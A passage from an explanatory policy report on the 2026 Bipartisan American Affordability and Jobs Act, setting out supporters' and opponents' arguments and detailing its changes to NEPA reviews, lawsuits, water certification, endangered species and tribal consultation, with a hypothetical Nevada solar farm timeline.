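Business groups then repeated the top of that range. Before the bill came out, the Business Roundtable's *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Would Help America Build Faster* described $1.5 trillion as "potential investment held back by permitting delays." Its estimates of lost economic output and household power supply also match McKinsey's. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the four sponsors in *Support for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that about $1.5 trillion in projects was waiting for approval. Its examples included bridges, ports, broadband lines and water systems.

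If the White House took its figure of "$1.5 trillion in new energy investment" from McKinsey, it misdescribed the estimate. McKinsey's total covers more than energy, and it counts projects that companies and governments had already proposed. Many of them would go ahead without the Act, though later. No law can cut permitting time to zero, either. If the Act shortened the average wait by one year, the same arithmetic implies that roughly $240 billion to $280 billion of spending would leave the process sooner. McKinsey valued a one-year cut at $22 billion or more in returns on invested capital, which is a substantial benefit but much smaller than the White House's figure.

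### Reviews out of proportion to their benefits

The Institute for Progress, which promotes faster innovation and construction, and the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, supported the bill but cared less about which industry would gain. Both think tanks argued that environmental review had grown far beyond its original purpose.

The Institute for Progress says NEPA reviews are burdensome and vulnerable to lawsuits. Agencies spend time adding pages to guard against lawsuits, but those pages may have little effect on their decisions. On this view, Congress could shorten reviews considerably without losing much environmental protection, because other laws set the limits on pollution and harm to wildlife.

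But the Act also changes two of those other laws, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, so supporters need a separate argument for those changes.

The R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) also argues that slow reviews can hurt the environment. It cites R Street's earlier finding that environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average, a figure from before Congress set deadlines in 2023. It also notes that transmission and clean-energy projects made up 42% of those under review at the Energy Department in 2021. But the Energy Department does not lease federal land for drilling or approve interstate gas pipelines, so its caseload is weak evidence of the mix of projects across the government.

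The two institutes also treated permit cancellations as part of the same problem. The Institute for Progress warned that political abuse of permits threatens every kind of infrastructure, whichever party holds power. R Street had reservations about other parts of the September bill, especially a requirement that data centers pay both the direct cost of connecting to the grid and a share of the existing system's cost, but it concluded that the bill overall would benefit the public.

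### Could Democrats have gotten a better bill?

Democrats who supported the bill argued against waiting for the next Congress because Trump, who will be president until January 2029, would not sign a version much more favorable to them. A Democratic majority probably could not enact such a version without him, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

The earlier talks gave them some reason for pessimism. In June, a leading Democrat asked for more progress on renewable energy approvals, and a White House official showed little willingness to give way, according to *Trump attacks on renewables ‘toxic’ to permitting talks* (Cama, 2026). Waiting would also have left wind and solar developers without the new protections in the meantime.

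However, it is hard to know which bills Trump would have vetoed. He endorsed the substitute amendment one day after its release, although it strengthened permit protection in some respects. He clearly wanted a permitting law, and a Democratic Congress might have been able to attach its version to a spending bill that he needed. Even if no better bill was possible, this one might not have been better than existing law, so a senator could accept the whole argument about Trump's veto and still vote no.

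### The bargain as an argument

The clean-energy side gave up the best-known environmental safeguards, so its case for the Act depends on more linked premises than any other side's. The table lists them.

| Premise | How it could be tested |
|---|---|
| Most power plants waiting to be built are wind, solar or storage | Factual: queue records and counts of finished plants |
| Federal reviews, lawsuits and a shortage of transmission hold many of them back | Factual: the histories of individual projects |
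| Permit protection will work against an administration that dislikes a project | A prediction: agency decisions and court rulings will test it |
| The added clean power will prevent more emissions than the added fossil fuel projects cause | A prediction: models can estimate it now, and later data can check them |
| Cleaner and cheaper power is worth some local damage and fewer chances to sue | A value judgment: evidence can inform it but not settle it |
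| No better bill could have become law before 2029 | Factual in form, but nobody can rerun the negotiations |

The premise about permit protection matters most in the short run. If it is wrong, clean-energy supporters will have accepted weaker environmental review mainly in exchange for transmission lines, which take years to build. If it is right but most solar and wind farms are delayed by something other than federal reviews, the Act will protect those projects without speeding up many of them.

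Supporters of pipelines and mines can argue for the Act without most of these premises. They do have to assume that federal reviews and lawsuits are a major cause of delay, and that agencies and courts will follow the new limits. Until 2029, the agencies will answer to a president who wants those projects built.

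## The case against the Act

Many of the Act's opponents liked its transmission provisions. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), written by an environmental law group about the September version, welcomes the changes to grid regulation as necessary for clean energy. These groups objected that, in exchange, the Act would weaken environmental reviews, make permits very hard for later presidents to change and reduce tribes' influence.

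CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* (2026) described a fight between labor unions and the clean energy industry on one side and environmental and tribal groups on the other. That description omits farmers and a few Republicans, whose main objection was to the transmission provisions.

### Reviews that can't stop a permit

Environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) argues in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* that the substitute amendment still "effectively repeals" NEPA by making it unenforceable. Under the amendment, a judge who finds a review inadequate can send it back to the agency but has to leave the permit in force (remand without vacatur). Bookbinder expects agencies to respond by doing as little as possible, and he imagines a two-page impact statement that finds no significant effects from a coal plant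 in an already polluted neighborhood. He says opponents probably wouldn't sue, because the most they could win is more paperwork.

He also objects to a cutoff that lets agencies disregard research published after they announce a review. If an agency announced a review of a mine in March and hydrologists then published a study showing that the mine would drain a town's wells, the agency wouldn't have to consider it, even if the town submitted it before comments closed the following spring.

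The Act also loosens some of the other laws that supporters say do more to protect the environment. Bookbinder writes that under its changes to the Clean Water Act, a state that refuses to certify a project must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no reasonable condition would have made it acceptable. A state that approves a project doesn't have to meet that standard.

Bookbinder makes a similar complaint about endangered species. The Interior Department can hand its consultation work to a state, even one with little interest in protecting wildlife. The safeguards in the substitute don't fully answer this. Developers can choose the federal agency instead, but those who expect an easier review from the state will choose the state. The arrangement can be ended if a state does the work badly, but that depends on the Interior Department's willingness to take the work back.

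Under the Act, agencies still have to study environmental effects and take public comments, and a court can still make them redo the work, so "repeal" is too strong a word for what happens to NEPA. An agency that wants to do a careful review can, but the quality of reviews will depend more on who runs the agency, and the sponsors have no good answer to that objection.

Bruce Westerman, the House Natural Resources chair, gave a harsher reply on the House floor, saying that groups opposed to the bill profited from dragging out the process until projects became too expensive (Brown, 2026, *Congress backs divisive reform to foundational environmental laws*). This attacks the opponents' motives and doesn't address Bookbinder's prediction about agencies. But Bookbinder's memo supports part of Westerman's complaint. In it, Bookbinder objects to shorter reviews partly because long ones give environmental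 groups time to organize against a project. Bookbinder counts this time, which a developer would call delay, as a benefit of NEPA.

### Permits that bind the next president

Earthjustice accused the sponsors of trying to "cast permits in stone." In its guide, the group noted that the September bill made no exception for cases where a new administration concludes that its predecessor broke the law in issuing a permit. The group also warned that the bill protected projects of all kinds, although the sponsors probably had wind farms in mind.

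According to Bookbinder, the substitute made this part of the bill worse. A project with a federal permit would be largely immune from later changes in federal law, and an agency that tried to apply those changes could owe the developer a lot of money if a court ruled against it. He doubts any agency would take the risk. Future presidents who wanted to reduce emissions would therefore have to work around every permit their predecessors had issued.

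The timing strengthens this objection. The Act protects permits in effect on or after November 6, 2026, and Trump's agencies will decide which permits to issue until January 2029. Aaron Weiss, director of the conservation group Center for Western Priorities, warned that the law could lock in drilling, mining and data centers on public land for decades (quoted in Groetzinger 2026, *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*). Teresa Leger Fernández, a New Mexico Democrat, told the House that the bill gave Trump too much power over which projects would go ahead.

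The Democratic sponsors wanted this protection because of the halted wind farms. Congress probably could not have protected wind farms from Trump without also protecting gas pipelines from a Democratic successor. The exception for harm to human health or the environment leaves agencies some room to act, though how much will depend largely on how broadly courts read it.

The Act protects a project only once its developer has the permits, so timing remains a problem. If the administration approves gas projects quickly and leaves solar projects waiting, the rule will protect far more gas than solar, even though it treats both the same. The sponsors' separate ban on treating some types of project worse than others is meant to prevent this.

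### The tribal objections

The September bill rewrote the Section 106 process, which gives tribes a say before an agency approves a project that could damage a sacred site. Barrington (2026), in *BAAJA’s Empty Promises to Tribal Nations*, objected that under the bill an agency "may consult" tribes when it identifies the places at stake, but doesn't have to. The agency would then decide by itself whether the project would harm those places. If it found harm, tribes would have 30 days to respond.

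Often only the tribe knows that a place is sacred. An agency that draws up its list without asking the tribe could miss a site, and nobody would consider the damage to it. Barrington also thought the bill's definition was too narrow, because it covered places where a significant event "occurred." A spring that a community uses in its ceremonies might not qualify if no such event had happened there. Other provisions would have let the Interior Department take over tribal preservation offices that missed deadlines. Barrington blamed the missed deadlines on years of federal underfunding.

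Supporters replied that the bill would strengthen the position of tribes. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, said the bill guaranteed them a role throughout the process. The Institute for Progress warned that the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, which writes the rules for these reviews, was about to weaken tribal consultation, and that a statute would prevent this. Barrington answered that existing law required consultation and no rule could remove that duty. The council's draft rule also gave tribes 60 days to review an agency's findings, twice as long as the bill did.

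Barrington doubted that the changes would save much time. Of the roughly 120,000 federal projects and other actions reviewed under Section 106 each year, 98% end with a finding of no adverse effect. That figure doesn't measure how long the reviews took, and a supporter could use it to argue that many of them are unnecessary. Barrington's stronger point is about staffing. Federal grants to state preservation offices had been flat at about $62 million since fiscal year 2023, and those offices handled 101,200 reviews in 2025. That is around $600 per review, even if the offices spent the grants on nothing else.

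The substitute addressed some of these objections. Bookbinder, who opposed the bill, wrote that the substitute retreated from most of the procedural changes. Sovereign Energy (2026), a nonprofit that works with tribes and pueblos in the Southwest, credited tribal advocacy with several important revisions. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the substitute required agencies to consult tribal preservation officers about any development that could affect tribes. But the center also found that the substitute removed language on how to handle places of traditional religious or cultural value, Buffalo's Fire reported in *‘Oil and gas’ tribes begin voicing opposition to BAAJA* (2026).

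Other objections applied to the version that passed. Groetzinger notes that an agency can decide how large an area a project affects before consulting tribes, and can move ahead if a tribe doesn't respond within 30 days. Bookbinder points to a clause that lets an agency approve a harmful project if "other considerations" outweigh historic preservation. Agencies could already approve harmful projects, but the new clause makes it easier to dismiss what a tribe says, and the Act makes that decision hard to challenge in court. Sovereign Energy also objected to limits on tribes' authority over water quality and to the new title on nuclear licensing and uranium enrichment.

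The National Congress of American Indians rejected the whole bill, saying that later amendments could not undo the harm. Some tribes that opposed it depend on fossil fuels. The MHA Nation in North Dakota has produced oil for more than 20 years, and the Northern Arapaho Tribe calls itself "an oil and gas tribe." Both supported energy development but wanted a real say over it. The Northern Arapaho left the Coalition of Large Tribes on November 16 after reports that the coalition had offered to help senators draft some of the disputed text. The tribe's chairman said the coalition's director had not consulted its members first.

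In the Senate, this dispute was a bigger obstacle than the bill's effect on emissions, according to Canary Media's *Why tribal rights have become key to the energy permitting debate* (2026). Nearly 30 Democrats backed a proposal by Adam Schiff of California to delete the historic-preservation section. Heatmap News' *How Tribal Rights Became Central to the Permitting Debate* (2026) reported that Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, dismissed the idea because it would lose the bill Republican votes. Lisa Murkowski, the Alaska Republican who chairs the Indian Affairs Committee, was working with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, on a narrower change, but neither proposal got a vote.

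Heinrich also said the substitute would write tribal consultation into law. That addresses the fear that agencies would stop consulting, but many tribes worried more about what would happen after they were consulted. His reply to Schiff about counting votes may have been correct, but it doesn't defend the section on its merits. Sovereign Energy says the sponsors consulted no tribes during 18 months of drafting. Tribes won revisions within six weeks of the bill's release, which suggests that earlier talks could have settled more of the dispute. New Mexico's three House members, all Democrats, voted against their senator's bill.

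### The argument for waiting until January

Other Democrats wanted a permitting law but thought their party should wait until January to write it. The party would then control both chambers and their committees, so it could hold hearings and choose the starting text. The 2026 bill changed four major environmental and preservation laws at once, and Weiss complained that no committee had held a hearing or voted on it. The House Rules Committee then voted 8-5 to bar all amendments.

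Sixteen House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to allow amendments, warning that the text could seriously weaken environmental safeguards. Johnson said he expected many Democrats to vote for the bill and that it "shouldn't be a partisan thing" (Castro, 2026, *Johnson predicts Democratic support for controversial infrastructure bill*). That didn't address the request, but he had a practical reason to refuse it. The bill had about a month left before it died, and any change would have sent it back to the Senate, where Republicans and Democrats had already failed to agree on amendments.

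The Democratic sponsors' main answer was that Trump would veto anything much better. That is a serious problem for anyone who wanted to wait for a better bill, and equally for anyone who hopes to fix the Act now. Jared Huffman of California, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, has proposed changes that would leave the transmission provisions alone. They would weaken permit protection, let courts stop illegal projects again, restore protections for tribes and endangered species, and require full reviews of data centers on public land. Weiss said members who had voted yes despite their doubts now had a responsibility to pass these fixes.

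Huffman's proposals will be hard to enact. Until December, Republicans needed Democratic votes for the NEPA changes they wanted. Now that they have those changes, they have much less reason to bargain, and Trump can veto the proposals. Johnson predicted that Democrats would not want to undo the law, because it would help every district.

Democrats who wanted to wait were therefore right that passing the bill would reduce their party's bargaining power. But waiting was also risky, since four years of earlier attempts had won the party almost nothing on transmission. This time it at least got the transmission provisions in the same law.

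### Landowners, states and Republicans who voted no

In *Senate Permitting Bill Needs Some Additional Protections* (The Farmer's Exchange, 2026), three analysts at the American Farm Bureau Federation warned that the September bill would make FERC's unused siting power usable. Under the bill, FERC could approve large lines outside the national interest corridors, and a developer with its permit could go to federal court to take the land.

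Letting developers use a federal permit to avoid state rules on forced sales would weaken landowners' bargaining position, even if the developer never went to court. Suppose a company offers a farmer $40,000 to run a line across a field. If state law would make the company pay the farmer's legal fees and more than the market price in a forced sale, the farmer can hold out for a better offer. If the company can use a federal permit to avoid those rules, the farmer has less to bargain with. The analysts noted that the bill did not require developers to document that they had negotiated in good faith before taking land.

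State governments also stood to lose influence. The September text required FERC to take up a qualifying line if the state had not approved it within a year. The Farm Bureau considered a year too short for a disputed route through several counties. A regional plan by utilities and grid operators could replace a state's finding that a line was needed. Existing utilities had a commercial reason to object, because the September bill would have ended their right of first refusal and exposed them to competition.

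However, the Farm Bureau thought the bill did too little in some areas of environmental law. It supported the NEPA changes but wanted Congress to limit which waters the Clean Water Act covers.

The sponsors responded to landowners, and by November 20 the Farm Bureau had moved from opposing the bill to being neutral. Martin (2026), in *Farm Bureau Changes Position on BAAJA*, described new requirements to notify owners, restore land after construction and follow standards for dealing with families along a route. It is unclear how many of these requirements became law, because senators blocked the last package of changes on November 19. Ten days after becoming neutral, the Farm Bureau said it was disappointed that the Senate had declined to consider amendments on property rights, according to KXEL's *Farm Bureau disappointed Senate didn’t address property rights concerns* (2026).

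Such protections would make the taking of land fairer, but they wouldn't resolve the objection of Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who opposed giving the federal government this power at all. In 2024 he fought an Energy Department plan for a transmission corridor across his state (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Fights to Defend Missouri Landowners From a Federal Takeover*, 2024). After voting against the bill, he said it favored data centers and industry at farmers' expense, Bommarito Consulting reported. Only 11 of the 213 House Republicans who voted opposed the bill.

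Supporters of federal siting reply that one state should not be able to block a line that several others need. Farmers can already lose land to power lines under state law, so the Act mainly changes who decides and on what terms. But that change matters a great deal to a farmer whose state might have rejected the line, and better notice doesn't make up for it.

### The disputed facts

Evidence can't settle how much a sacred spring or a family farm should count against a power line. It can help with four other disputes that bear on whether the Act was worth its price:

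- how much delay federal reviews and lawsuits cause
- whether permit protection will help wind and solar projects under an administration that dislikes them
- how much new transmission the Act will bring about
- whether any of these changes will get electricity to AI data centers sooner

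## New limits on environmental reviews and lawsuits

The Act changes whether a federal agency has to review a project, what the review covers, how long it may take, and what a judge can do if the review is inadequate. The change to judges' powers is the largest. Congress in 2023 and the Supreme Court in 2025 had already made major changes in the other areas.

### Which projects get a review

NEPA applies only to a "major federal action." Congress defined that term in 2023 and listed seven kinds of action that never qualify, such as enforcement cases. Section 1102 of the Act lengthens the list. More Than Just Parks counted 15 kinds in the text the Senate passed, including some gas pipeline work and geothermal test projects. According to the ENR and EPW Democrats, the list also includes transportation projects with a federal share under $10 million, and federally funded broadband lines along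 a route an agency has already studied.

*BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026) describes some of these as categorical exclusions, but they fall outside NEPA altogether. An agency that uses a categorical exclusion must still check for extraordinary circumstances, while an action outside NEPA doesn't require that check. The Act also creates true categorical exclusions. The R Street Institute's examples include new wires on existing power lines and larger pipelines in existing rights-of-way.

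For actions that NEPA does cover, section 1105 gives agencies more ways to avoid a long review. The Congressional Research Service summarized the September version of this section, and the section isn't on the Democrats' list of later changes. An agency can combine two or more categorical exclusions for one project. For example, one exclusion might cover a buried cable and another a short access road. The agency can't combine overlapping exclusions that depend on size or cost, so it presumably couldn't use two 20-acre exclusions to cover 40 acres. Section 1108 deals with agencies borrowing one another's exclusions, which they have been able to do since 2023.

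An agency can also skip its own review if a state, a tribe or another federal process has produced an equivalent one. California has a state law much like NEPA, so a solar farm on federal land there might need only the state's study. In an October memo, Bookbinder objected that the bill set no standard for the quality of the substitute review. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, however, the other review must be "functionally equivalent." Agencies and courts will have to decide how closely the two reviews must match.

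Once the lead agency has chosen a level of review, the other agencies have to accept it. A developer may ask for a full environmental impact statement instead of a shorter environmental assessment. Developers have sometimes had good reason to want the full statement, because opponents can challenge an assessment by arguing that the project needed one. That reason is weaker now that a successful lawsuit under NEPA can't stop the project.

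Agencies have to write these changes into their own procedures by June 1, 2027, 180 days after the signing. Most of them had only recently rewritten those procedures, after the Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its government-wide regulations in 2025. The Act gives the Council the smaller role of promoting a standard approach across agencies. Until the new procedures are ready, developers and agencies may disagree about how the Act applies to reviews already under way.

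### What the review has to cover

Under the 2023 law, an agency preparing an impact statement studied feasible alternatives that met the purpose of the project. Section 1106 now requires it to drop any option that doesn't meet the sponsor's goals, More Than Just Parks reports. For example, a developer might want to build a 400-megawatt solar farm on a site where a 300-megawatt layout would avoid the best wildlife habitat. If the developer defines its goal as 400 megawatts, the agency might have to exclude the smaller layout. This would shorten the review but remove a comparison that can lead to a better design.

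Under the research cutoff that Bookbinder criticized, no agency "shall be required to consider" studies published after it announces a review, though it can choose to. Previously, he says, agencies had to consider everything people submitted before the comment deadline. An impact statement can take two years, so the evidence behind a decision could be two years out of date. A cutoff at the end of the comment period would have prevented most last-minute delays while excluding less research.

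The substitute made clear that an agency can reuse analysis from a different but similar project. This could save significant time for solar farms in the same valley, where much of the work on soil, dust and wildlife would otherwise be repeated.

The Supreme Court had already made the main change to which environmental effects agencies must study. *Seven County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved the railway after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A federal appeals court threw out the approval, partly because the board had not fully studied the extra oil drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects, and that judges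 owe agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail.

Under the decision, an agency may still have to study effects of the project itself that appear later or farther away, such as polluted runoff that harms fish many miles downstream. But it doesn't have to study the oil wells just because the railway would make them more profitable. Bookbinder's October memo goes too far in describing the decision as ending the study of a project's "indirect effects."

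According to the same memo, the Act puts the Court's deference standard into the statute, so a future Court could not easily abandon it. In the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), Section 1101 also describes NEPA as a procedure for considering reasonably foreseeable effects on the human environment "of the United States." It adds that nothing in NEPA "mandates a particular outcome," as courts had said for decades.

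The Act's more important addition is to remove judges' discretion to cancel a project's approval over NEPA violations. The Court had left them some discretion in *Seven County*, writing that a flawed impact statement does not necessarily require a judge to cancel the approval, at least without reason to think that the agency might have rejected the project after a better review.

### Deadlines that developers can enforce

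The main deadlines, for impact statements and environmental assessments, have not changed since 2023. The 2023 law also let a developer ask a court to set a new schedule when an agency was late.

The Act adds deadlines for the steps before the final document, along with unusual penalties. The September bill would require senior career officials responsible for a late review to spend at least half of each workweek on it, according to Bookbinder's October memo. The head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency finished the review. The substitute kept the travel ban and extended it to the head of the Army Corps of Engineers. Bookbinder doubts that these penalties are constitutional. Even if they are constitutional, they won't help much where an agency is late because it has too few biologists or archaeologists.

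Section 1403 sets another deadline for decisions that need neither an assessment nor an impact statement. An agency must approve or reject a complete application within one year, and the developer can sue if it doesn't. Johansson notes that damages are available in some circumstances. Earthjustice (2026) warned that the substitute's wording might cover broadcasting licenses, workplace safety approvals and security clearances, because the bill didn't define "project." Earthjustice hadn't had time to study this fully, and a court might read the provision more narrowly.

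An official who runs out of time can meet the deadline by rejecting the application, and a developer who then has to start again may lose more time than an extension would have taken. Shorter deadlines in existing law still apply.

### How long opponents have to sue, and who can

Section 1110 gives opponents 150 days to bring a NEPA case. The previous limit was six years, the general period for suing the federal government under section 2401(a) of Title 28 of the US Code. The debate over the bill also included a five-year figure for the previous limit, which is wrong.

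Some large projects already had a limit shorter than six years on lawsuits. For highway projects, it was 150 days after the government published notice of its decision. For projects in FAST-41, an optional federal program that coordinates permits for large infrastructure, it was two years, which the Act also shortens. The new deadline makes the most difference to projects that had neither limit, including many solar farms and power lines on federal land.

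The shorter deadline probably won't stop many serious lawsuits. Bookbinder, who opposed almost everything else in the NEPA title, wrote in October that 150 days is "more than enough time" for people who took part in the review. They can begin with a one-page petition and make their full argument months later. People who learn about a project only when construction starts will usually miss the deadline, but under the new rules most of them couldn't sue anyway.

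Even people who commented during the review can sue only over issues they raised themselves, according to Bookbinder's October memo. Previously, one group could sue over a problem that another had pointed out, because the agency had already had a chance to respond to it. Suppose a rancher tells the agency that a solar farm will lower the water table, and a conservation group comments only on birds. The conservation group can no longer bring the groundwater claim, even if the rancher can't afford a lawyer. Groups will probably file longer comments that cover every possible issue, which would give agencies more to read and answer.

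Opponents must also show an injury "amounting to direct harm." The Constitution already requires an actual or imminent injury, so courts will have to work out what "direct" adds. It could exclude people who hike near a site but don't live there, or change very little. Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues (2026) complained in a letter to House leaders, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, that Congress had written no committee report on the bill. Without one, judges will have little evidence of what the sponsors meant.

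NEPA cases now start in a federal appeals court. Before the Act, most started in a district court, and the losing side could then appeal. Removing one of the two stages may save more time than the new filing deadline, because it shortens the cases that people do bring. In effect, the Act extends much of the system for gas pipelines to other projects. Challenges to FERC's pipeline approvals already went straight to an appeals court, and challengers had to raise their issues with FERC first.

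### Remand without vacatur

If the challengers win, section 1110 allows the court only "to remand, without vacatur or issuance of an injunction." The permit "shall remain in effect" while the agency corrects its work, and the judge can't order construction to stop. *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, summarizes this part of the law as a limit on courts' power to halt projects that violate certain laws.

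The bill's ban on injunctions probably covers NEPA lawsuits brought under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, although some supporters argued that judges could still issue injunctions in those cases. As Sankar (2026) explains in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, NEPA contains no right to sue, so people have always enforced it through the Administrative Procedure Act. A ban that exempted those lawsuits would apply to nothing. Sankar works for Earthjustice and opposed the bill, but his reading fits the words "only remedy" in section 1110 much better than the supporters' does.

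The practical effect depends on how often judges would otherwise have stopped projects. Bookbinder concedes in his October memo that this change alters less than it might seem, because judges had already become more reluctant to cancel permits, given that the agency usually reaches the same decision after fixing its review. But opponents could also use the threat of an injunction to negotiate. A company that feared losing a year of construction had a reason to move a road or protect a spring in return for a settlement. Opponents now have much less to offer in that negotiation.

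Seventeen state attorneys general raised concerns about the NEPA court provisions and other parts of the bill in a letter on November 9. C2ES Action, a climate group that supported the bill, accepted in its own letter, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (S. 5653)* (2026), that the states had raised "hard questions." The group hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to analyze them.

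A judge can still temporarily stop a project for violating some statutes other than NEPA, although Bookbinder says that challengers must now show a "substantial likelihood" of winning rather than just a likelihood. Lawyers who want to stop construction will therefore look harder for violations of the Endangered Species Act, which also limits what an agency may approve.

### State water certification and wetland permits

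Section 401 of the Clean Water Act already gave states no more than one year to certify a project. The 2026 Act mainly changes what they may consider. A 2023 EPA rule let states consider how the whole activity would affect their waters. Johansson reports that the 2026 Act limits the review to direct discharges into navigable waters. If a dam would release clean water but leave too little in the river for fish, a state may now find it harder to impose conditions on the flow.

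Bookbinder goes further, saying the Act exempts gas pipelines and power lines from certification, except for minor discharges such as those from a pipeline's compressor stations. If courts agree, New York could not refuse a project like the Constitution pipeline because of damage from digging across streams. States that refuse certification face the higher standard of proof he described, "clear and convincing evidence." They get a transition period to write rules on what makes an application complete, and they must tell a developer what is missing.

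The EPA (2026) said that its own rule of December 2 would return certification to its proper purpose of protecting water quality. According to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026), the rule also limits reviews to discharges. It bars states and tribes from asking a developer to withdraw and resubmit an application, a step that could restart the one-year review period. A later administration could repeal the rule, as Biden's EPA did with a similar one from Trump's first term, but it could not repeal the limits in the Act.

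These changes will save little time for most projects, since states already had to decide within a year. The exceptions are cases like the Constitution pipeline, whose developer applied in August 2013, withdrew and resubmitted its application twice, and was refused in April 2016. A strict one-year limit would have ended that process about 20 months earlier, but the developer still would not have won approval. The narrower grounds for refusal therefore matter more to pipeline companies than the deadline.

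The Act's biggest change for wetlands is to the Army Corps' nationwide permits, general permits that apply across the country. Many cap wetland loss at half an acre, and the Corps usually has 45 days to object after it receives a complete notice. The Act doubles the life of a nationwide permit from five years to ten and narrows the effects the Corps must consider when it writes one. It also requires the Corps to keep several permits in place, including those for oil and gas pipelines, roads and railways, and stormwater systems. The substitute added one for restoring wetlands and streams.

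This protects developers from sudden interruptions more than it speeds up ordinary approvals. In 2020 a federal judge in Montana blocked use of the nationwide permit for new oil and gas pipelines across the country because the Corps had not consulted the wildlife agencies. The Supreme Court lifted most of that order within three months. Under the Act, Bookbinder writes, a court that finds a wetland permit violates the Clean Water Act can order a fix only for an "imminent and substantial danger" to health or the environment, which might not include the slow loss of a marsh.

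Section 402 permits, which allow the discharge of pollution from a pipe, would also last ten years instead of five, so power plants that discharge cooling water would have to renew them half as often. In many states this would make little difference, because an old permit stays in force while the state considers a renewal.

### Endangered species

Before the Act, a formal consultation under section 7 of the Endangered Species Act was supposed to take 135 days: 90 days for the consultation and 45 for the wildlife agency to write its opinion. This period began only when the agency had the information it needed, and the developer could agree to an extension. Informal discussions and field surveys could take much longer than the formal stage. Desert tortoises, for example, spend most of the year underground, so a developer who misses the spring survey season may have to wait months.

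Section 1302 revises the consultation timetable, but this will often have little effect on total project time, because the consultation usually runs alongside the NEPA review. If the impact statement takes 24 months and the consultation takes five, cutting the consultation to three months doesn't speed up the permit. Faster consultation helps most when a project needs only a short NEPA review, or when the wildlife agency is the last to finish.

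A state that wants to take over consultations under section 1304 can qualify based on its "current or future" ability to do the work. A state with enough biologists might finish sooner than an overworked federal office, but one that has to hire and train staff could take longer at first. Developers can choose the federal agency instead, which limits the risk of delay.

The Institute for Progress also points to a definition of the best available scientific evidence, the standard agencies must use in a consultation. A clear definition could reduce arguments over which studies count, but it might also exclude useful evidence about rare species, which few scientists have studied.

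### Historic preservation

Reviews under Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act had no overall time limit. State and tribal preservation officers generally had 30 days to respond to each of the agency's findings. A simple case could end after one letter, but negotiations over damage to a site could last for months.

The Act keeps the basic review process but gives the federal agency more control over it. Earthjustice says the substitute dropped the September bill's statement that agencies "may consult" tribes, which leaves in place an older provision that they "shall consult" them. The substitute also dropped a narrower test for which places qualify for protection. But the Act keeps new definitions of which projects and harms count, and it gives federal officials more freedom to decide when a review applies. Tribal objections to these changes concern influence as well as time.

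A 30-day limit on responses saves almost no time in routine cases, because that was already the usual period. The clause on "other considerations" would save more time in disputed cases, because it lets an agency end a long negotiation. This could save months for a power line that crosses hundreds of historic sites, largely by removing the pressure to reach an agreement.

### A solar farm under both sets of rules

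A hypothetical 400-megawatt solar farm on federal desert land in Nevada needs a right-of-way from the Bureau of Land Management. The land contains several archaeological sites and habitat for the threatened Mojave desert tortoise, but no protected wetlands. The Bureau decides that the project needs a full impact statement and begins the review as soon as the application is complete. The table shows months from that date, assuming that the Bureau meets its two-year deadline and issues the right-of-way immediately afterward.

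| Step | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | Covers feasible alternatives that meet the project's purpose; research submitted during the comment period counts | Leaves out alternatives that don't meet the developer's goals; the Bureau can ignore research published after the start |
| Tortoise consultation | Fish and Wildlife Service | Fish and Wildlife Service, or Nevada if the state has taken over and the developer agrees |
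| Archaeological sites | Bureau consults and tries to negotiate ways to reduce harm | Bureau consults but can decide that other considerations outweigh the harm |
| Right-of-way issued | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| Last day for a NEPA lawsuit | Month 96, or month 48 if the project is in FAST-41 | Month 29 |
| First court to hear the case | District court | Appeals court |
| If the review is inadequate | Judge may cancel the right-of-way or stop construction | Bureau corrects the review while construction continues |

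If nobody sues and the Bureau would have met its deadline anyway, the Act doesn't get the developer a permit sooner unless it lets the project qualify for a shorter review. But the risk of a new NEPA lawsuit ends after about five months, instead of six years (or two years for FAST-41 projects). That could make it easier to borrow money for construction.

The difference is much larger if opponents sue and win. Suppose they file in month 28. Under the old rules, a district judge might find the review inadequate in month 46 and cancel the right-of-way. If the Bureau needs a year to fix the review, construction stops until month 58. Under the Act, an appeals court might find the same flaw in month 42, but the crews would keep working. By the time the Bureau finished its new analysis in month 54, including its study of alternatives to the solar farm, the farm could already be complete.

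Opponents could sue again over the corrected review, so the dispute might not end in month 29, but a second NEPA case couldn't stop the project either. An Endangered Species Act claim over the tortoise would be a greater risk to the developer, because NEPA's ban on injunctions doesn't cover it.

A gas plant on the same land would follow the same path, but it would also need a state air permit and a pipeline connection, and it might need water permits if the pipeline crossed protected streams. The Act could remove more steps for the gas plant than for the solar farm, because some pipeline work no longer needs a NEPA review and the state has less power to object over water. The gas company would also gain the same protection from a NEPA injunction, even if the Bureau had failed to study the plant's pollution properly.

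## How much delay reviews and lawsuits cause

The Act can save developers only the time they lose to reviews and lawsuits. Supporters often describe that delay with a figure that never fit a typical review, four and a half years for an environmental impact statement. The figure was already out of date in April 2026, when *Permitting Reform to Deliver Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a lobbying sheet from the engineering companies' trade association, ACEC, put the average above 4.5 years.

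### How long reviews take

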